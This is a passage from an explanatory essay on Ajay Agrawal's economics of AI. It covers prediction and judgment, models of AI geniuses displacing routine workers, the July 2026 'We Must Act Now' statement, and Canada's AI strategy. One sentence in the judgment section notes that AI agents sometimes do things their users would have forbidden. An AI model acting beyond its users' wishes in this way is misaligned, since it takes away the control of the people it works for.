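The reply is right about how language models produce text, but if essays and computer programs all count as predictions, calling AI a prediction technology is little help in working out which jobs it can do next. The list of complements also has a problem. In 2018 the machine made a prediction and someone or something else usually acted on it, so action was expected to gain value. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, writing the code, running it and fixing the errors. In this work, action is no longer a separate complement to the machine's prediction, because the machine also acts.

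Data has also become a more complicated complement. Goldfarb says that developers in the first stage of training need more data but care little about which data they get, although particular data can matter later. A firm can now buy a capable model without collecting any data of its own.

### Whether machines can learn judgment

The 2018 model assumes that only humans can exercise judgment. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, agreed that analysing large amounts of data could not replace judgment. He pointed out that a university can train AI to predict applicants' grades but does not know how admitting people with high grades will affect its reputation and finances in the long run. In 2024, Agrawal told the Technology Policy Institute that "there has been zero advance in machines having judgment." In science, he said, people still had to decide what to invent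 and how serious a mistake would be.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgment into two skills. "Payoff judgment" is knowing what to do in a given situation, such as which treatment suits a diagnosis, and is close to the original idea of judgment. "Opportunity judgment", which is new, is noticing that something is worth starting or could be improved. Both differ from implementation, the work of carrying out the improvement, which AI makes easier.

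In the simplest version of their model, the value of working on a task is

V = γM / (1 − γ),

where *γ* is the chance of spotting another improvement each time and *M* is the net benefit of making one. Someone with a *γ* of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and someone with a *γ* of 0.8 makes four. If a tool raises *M* from 1 to 2, the first person gains 1 and the second gains 4. Opportunity judgment therefore becomes more valuable as tools improve. Payoff judgment usually does too, unless people with better tools reduce their own effort so much that they succeed less often.

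Some evidence supports this. In an experiment by Roldán-Monés at a university debating competition, an AI tool helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer, while stronger debaters improved in areas such as credibility and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as implementation and the other qualities as judgment, though they acknowledge the experiment did not measure the two separately.

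The model's weakness is that the tool does not improve anyone's *γ*. According to the paper's introduction, generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgment, but in the main results the tool helps only with implementation. If the tool in the example also raised everyone's *γ* to 0.8, both people would end up with a value of 8. The weaker one would gain 7 and the stronger one 4, and the advantage of better judgment would disappear.

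A similar problem affects the paper's most surprising conclusion, that better tools may make full automation less attractive. The argument is that someone must specify an automated system's judgment in advance, while a person with a good tool can adapt. But in the model, progress in AI can improve the tool without improving the automated system. In practice, the same language models power both, and an AI agent can try another approach if its first one fails.

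Goldfarb has gone further than the formal models by accepting that machines can learn to predict judgment if they have enough data, leaving people to make higher-level choices. (He credits Prat with this idea, although Prat's published comment argues the opposite.) But he sees limits, because there may never be enough data on some judgments, people's tastes change, and organisations leave much of what they want unstated. He describes a manager at a large health-care organisation who hears more than 20 proposals a week for AI tools and chooses one or two. To choose well, the manager has to know which decisions the staff want to control and who would resist a change.

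The earlier bank example suggests where to draw the line between prediction and judgment. Much of the $20 cost of a wrongful refusal is a prediction, because the bank could estimate from its records how many refused customers leave. But data can't settle how much the bank should care about embarrassing an honest person at a shop counter.

During a long software task, AI agents decide what to try next and whether the result is good enough, which the 2025 definitions count as opportunity and payoff judgment. Agrawal's claim that only people have judgment therefore no longer accurately describes what machines can do, though it is more convincing as a claim about whose wishes the work should serve. Agents still sometimes do things their users would have forbidden had they thought to, which supports Goldfarb's point about unstated goals.

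It also matters whose judgment a machine has learned. Goldfarb tells firms that choosing an AI vendor means delegating part of their judgment to it, so they should decide what matters to them before the sales meeting. He acknowledges that, in the extreme case, such delegation would give a few developers extraordinary power, because AI applies their judgment wherever people use their models.

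## Public positions on jobs, policy and transformative AI

Agrawal's theory of cheap prediction leaves open whether AI will give people more work or less, and he has returned to the question repeatedly since 2019. He advised the Canadian government in 2025, and in July 2026 he helped organise a public warning about AI's economic effects.

### Who gains when a machine takes over a task

In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb called the effect of automating prediction on jobs ambiguous. Machines replace people whose work consists of prediction. Once a machine predicts well enough, it may also make sense to automate the decision that follows, in which case more people lose work. But better predictions can raise the productivity of people who still make decisions. They can also create jobs by making it worthwhile to take on decisions that nobody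 attempted before. Theory alone cannot determine which effects are larger.

By 2023 the three were defending automation more directly. *The Turing Transformation* argues that automating one worker's task can raise the value of another's skills. If AI learns to diagnose common illnesses, doctors lose part of their advantage, but a nurse who is good at treating and reassuring patients can handle cases that used to need a doctor. Nurses outnumber doctors and earn less, so this kind of automation could reduce inequality.

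The title is a reply to Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who warned in 2022 of a "Turing trap", in which machines built to imitate people make workers easy to replace, and wealth and power then go to whoever controls the machines. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was blunter in remarks quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), calling the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Both want to steer AI towards complementing workers.

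The nurse example shows why this is hard to do by looking at the technology. The same diagnostic system is a substitute for the doctor and a complement to the nurse, so a rule against AI that imitates doctors would protect doctors' incomes at nurses' expense. But the example assumes that the system can only diagnose. If AI can soon plan treatment and talk to patients as well, the nurse's gain is temporary and Brynjolfsson's worry applies again.

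In January 2026 Agrawal, McHale and Oettl examined how AI could raise workers' productivity without automating their tasks. Workers could still lose their jobs in this case, although it is the most reassuring one for them. If ten translators each handle 25% more documents and customers want no more translation than before, eight can do all the work.

### When genius becomes cheap

These arguments mostly concern AI that is good at particular tasks. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (June 2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb asked readers to imagine an island of millions of geniuses who can do anything on a computer, never stop working and accept modest wages. They thought the result could be prosperity or instability, depending partly on everyone else's choices.

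A few months later Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, made a formal model of a similar idea. Questions lie along a line, and people already know the answer to the one in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, as a paralegal does when applying precedent to an ordinary case. Geniuses create new knowledge, as a specialist physician does with a patient whose symptoms fit no usual pattern. If *d* is a question's distance from the known answer, a routine worker's answer is worth

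1 − d/q

up to the distance *q*. Beyond *q*, the answer is too uncertain to act on and is worth nothing. A genius can find the exact answer to any question, but the effort grows with distance, so the net value is

1 − ηd²,

where *η* measures how costly it is to create knowledge.

A manager decides who gets each question. The table uses invented numbers, where *q* is 0.25 and *η* is 2 for human geniuses and 3 for slightly less efficient AI geniuses.

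| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When geniuses are scarce, the manager should assign them to questions at a distance of 0.25, where routine workers stop being useful and geniuses add the most. The manager should not assign them to the hardest questions, because even a genius achieves less on those.

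When AI geniuses arrive, the manager at first gives them only the kinds of questions that human geniuses already handled. Human geniuses then move to the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is largest (0.25 in the table, compared with 0.07 at the middle distance). In the long run, the manager also reconsiders who should answer the easy questions. AI gives better answers than routine workers at every distance in the table, so enough AI would leave them with no work. Agrawal and his co-authors conclude that AI may displace routine workers completely if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

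The paper's examples of people who do "routine" work include medical residents and software developers who implement known algorithms, so the people at risk are often highly educated.

Agrawal expects AI's long-run effects to take time. In a 2026 interview with The Peak, *Ajay Agrawal on why AI needs moonshots to work*, he compared AI to 12 Nobel laureates given to an office to work from nine to five. He said nobody would know what to ask them for the first few months. He and Gans also point out that an AI system's proposals can look persuasive but fail in practice because of poor data or human factors. Firms will therefore need pilots and audits, according to an account by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

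### What would have to be true for workers to become redundant

In *Genius on Demand*, the manager has a fixed range of questions to hand out. The economist Luis Garicano objects that cheap AI could also increase the number of problems worth solving. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), a comment for the same NBER volume, he argues that workers who know less than the AI become redundant only if the AI can work without a person, there is more computing power than problems to use it on, and turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt costs too much.

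Suppose solving a problem is worth $1 and AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts. If it costs 50 cents to specify a task, supply the data and check the result, each new task yields an average surplus of 30 cents. Firms keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce, and people can then earn wages for work that saves some of it. If those steps cost 90 cents instead, firms create no new tasks. AI then takes over existing work, and less knowledgeable workers lose their jobs.

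Garicano's example of the first condition failing is radiology. AI has beaten radiologists on some benchmarks, but a person is still involved because real cases vary and because of legal liability. Radiologists' wages are at record levels. Software workers are less protected, since AI agents already finish long programming tasks alone. The argument about new tasks is more general, but it implies only that wages stay above zero. In the example, the less knowledgeable workers' wages depend on computing power being expensive, and would fall as the 30-cent surplus shrank.

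### An agenda for transformative AI

Garicano's comment and *Genius on Demand* belong to a larger project on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) identifies nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. They include standard economic subjects, such as growth, innovation and income distribution, and less usual ones, such as who holds decision-making power, how information flows, human well-being and safety risks.

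The same three economists edited the NBER volume *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). It contains sixteen analyses and opens with the idea of AI as genius on demand. The introduction reports that leading laboratories and researchers expect AI to match or exceed human abilities in almost every field, perhaps within a decade, but acknowledges that the predictions are uncertain.

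Agrawal therefore counts safety among the subjects that economists should study. Neither this nor his co-editors' views show how likely he thinks it is that people will lose control of AI. When The Peak asked what he would say to young people drawn to AI "doomerism", he talked about opportunity, describing a massive gap between what people could do with AI and what they are doing. He said he was "very optimistic". He expected some workers to sabotage AI to protect themselves, but only for a short time. His answer addresses pessimism about careers more than fears of catastrophe.

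### The statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 Agrawal, Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, released a three-paragraph statement called "We Must Act Now". They say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks they list include large-scale job losses, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build the institutions needed to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

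More than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed at its release, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later Axios reported nearly 2,000 signatories. The early signatories included OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). Korinek was on leave at Anthropic.

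In the press release, Agrawal said it was "not predetermined" whether AI would raise living standards broadly or concentrate wealth. He said the outcome would depend on how people redesigned their political and economic systems, and that they could not wait while relying on "institutional scaffolding that was optimized for a pre-high-fidelity-prediction world". This extends his argument for system-level change from firms to governments, whose institutions suit a time when prediction was expensive.

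The critics mostly objected to the word "steer". John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. The economics blogger Noah Smith refused to sign because the statement named no policies, and signing might have lent his name to proposals he had not seen. He also argued, in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* on his blog Noahpinion, that inventors cannot know whether their inventions will complement workers or replace them. His example was Hinton's forecast that AI would replace radiologists, whose hiring boomed instead.

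Smith also doubted that there was an emergency, because employment rates for Americans in their early twenties were about the same as before ChatGPT. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reports a more worrying figure that Brynjolfsson cites: employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was shrinking by more than 4% a year. Both figures could be right if young people are finding work in other occupations. But the second depends on which occupations count as exposed, and Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that five common measures of exposure disagree most about the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

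Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, also declined to sign the letter. In Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objected to building guardrails before anyone knew what AI's effects would be, and offered a version that asked instead for the ability to respond quickly. His version avoids guessing which inventions will help workers, but governments often respond slowly. Against such caution, Korinek argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". That is a good argument for preparing unemployment insurance or better statistics in advance, but a weaker one for choosing which kinds of AI to build, because a wrong choice could also be hard to reverse.

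Like the 2019 article, the statement leaves open whether AI will be good or bad for workers, and it lists both possibilities. But Agrawal now thinks larger effects are possible and wants governments to prepare for them sooner. The statement's final sentence is harder to reconcile with *The Turing Transformation*, which expressed doubt that avoiding automation was a useful goal for AI research. Acemoglu says that he helped revise the text and would not have signed the first version, so the wording may be a compromise. "Complements humans" could also be read as a goal for the whole economy, which a technology could meet while automating many individual tasks. Agrawal's own comment was about redesigning institutions and did not mention steering the technology, so it is closer to McAfee's version than the statement is.

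### From general policy to five national goals

Agrawal's earlier policy work was more cautious. *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, first published with Gans and Goldfarb in 2018, was largely a guide to trade-offs. It separated policies that affect how fast AI spreads from those that affect its consequences. Privacy rules influence how much data developers can use, liability rules determine who pays when a machine makes a mistake, and trade rules affect competition between countries. All three can speed up or slow down adoption. Labour and competition policy matter more for AI's later effects on jobs, inequality and the power of large firms.

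In September 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed Agrawal to a task force that had 30 days to recommend changes to the national AI strategy. Agrawal proposed five "moonshots", in health care, early literacy, homelessness, natural resources and defence. According to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, each was to have a single objective that would benefit many Canadians, require AI and not be delivered by the private sector. Possible targets included the share of Grade 3 children who cannot read proficiently and the time it takes to detect an air or sea incursion.

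Agrawal's main example is cutting average health-care waits to a tenth of their current length. He argues in his column *Canada Needs an AI 'Moonshot'* that private firms won't attempt this alone because the benefits are spread across society. Venture capital rewards speed and keeping competitors out, whereas shorter waits require hospitals and governments to share data, change their procedures and cooperate for years. AI could predict bottlenecks and help schedule staff, but one hospital buying such a tool on its own would not fix the system.

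This is a sound case for public leadership, although government is partly responsible for the market failure. Governments pay for most hospital care in Canada. If they paid more for shorter waits, private firms would have a reason to supply the tools. In his submission, Agrawal takes a step toward this by asking for budgets that depend on performance.

The target is more realistic than it sounds. Suppose 10,000 patients are waiting for a procedure, and each month hospitals treat 1,000 while another 1,000 join the queue. The average wait is ten months. If hospitals could treat 1,250 a month, a quarter more, and demand stayed the same, they would remove 9,000 people from the queue in three years and cut the wait by 90%, to about one month. After that, 1,000 treatments a month would keep it there.

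The same arithmetic makes his claim about jobs less certain. Agrawal argues that using AI to keep waiting times the same with fewer staff would destroy jobs, while trying to cut them by 90% would require more skilled people. But if AI let each team treat 25% more patients, the existing staff could clear the queue, and hospitals might then need fewer of them. His conclusion is more likely to hold if shorter waits attract patients who now go abroad or go without treatment. He reasons similarly about travel in The Peak, saying that very cheap flights to Mexico would increase demand for hotel rooms there.

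In the column, Agrawal also argues for "AI sovereignty", meaning that Canadians should keep meaningful control over the data, infrastructure and decision-making systems behind essential services. He doesn't want isolation or protectionism. Drawing on the theory of judgment, he reasons that a public service that runs on somebody else's AI may also apply somebody else's values. He wants governments to protect Canadian values through procurement, standards and long-term investment.

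### What Ottawa adopted

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the federal government published in June 2026, took up part of the idea. It creates an AI Missions Program, with C$200 million for a first mission in health care. Shorter emergency-room waits are among the mission's aims, but the strategy sets no figure for them and leaves the targets for later missions to be refined. Its priority sectors include natural resources but not homelessness or early literacy. Agrawal may have influenced the programme, but Cari Covent, another member of the task force, had also proposed AI "missions" that included reducing hospital waits.

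On another point, the strategy goes against Agrawal's advice. He wrote that Canada should judge its strategy by whether Canadians' lives improve, not by how widely they use AI, but one of the government's headline targets is to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The government also plans to spend C$500 million on a regional programme to speed up adoption and commercialisation, two and a half times the amount for the health mission. When The Peak asked about the strategy, Agrawal said only that "the proof will be in the pudding".

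The strategy also contains some evidence that individual tools can achieve a lot. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto uses CHARTWatch to warn staff hours before a patient deteriorates, and unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital switched it on. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but if the tool accounts for much of the fall, Canada should not neglect such projects while it waits for a redesign of the whole health system.

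### The task force's leanings and Agrawal's interests

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the task force "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies" in a Canadian Press story. She pointed out that it had no experts on labour and employment, although it included a researcher from a public-sector union. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, liked the government's urgency but asked who would make sure that every Canadian benefited.

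Agrawal's proposal answers Blit's question better than most, because he chose goals he thought industry would neglect. But the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* page lists him under "Scaling our champions and attracting investment" with three other members, including Sonia Sennik, the Lab's chief executive. In her submission, she recommended more support for networks such as the Lab.

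He also has business interests in AI. He co-founded Kindred, a maker of AI for industrial robots that the British online grocery company Ocado agreed to buy in 2020, and Sanctuary AI, which develops general-purpose robots. He is a co-founder and partner of Intrepid Growth Partners, a fund that invests in companies applying AI commercially, according to his biography at the Lab. He joined the board of Genpact, a listed services company, in 2019. According to disclosures published by the NBER and dated 15 October 2025, during the task force's work, he was then on the boards of Genpact and Sanctuary, was paid by the Lab and owned shares in several technology companies.

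The national strategy names Sanctuary as an example of Canada's strength in AI applications, and more public spending on AI could benefit companies like those Agrawal invests in. This doesn't show that his interests shaped his advice, and he disclosed most of them in his academic work. But the note beneath his column on the moonshots mentions only his university posts, the Lab and the task force.
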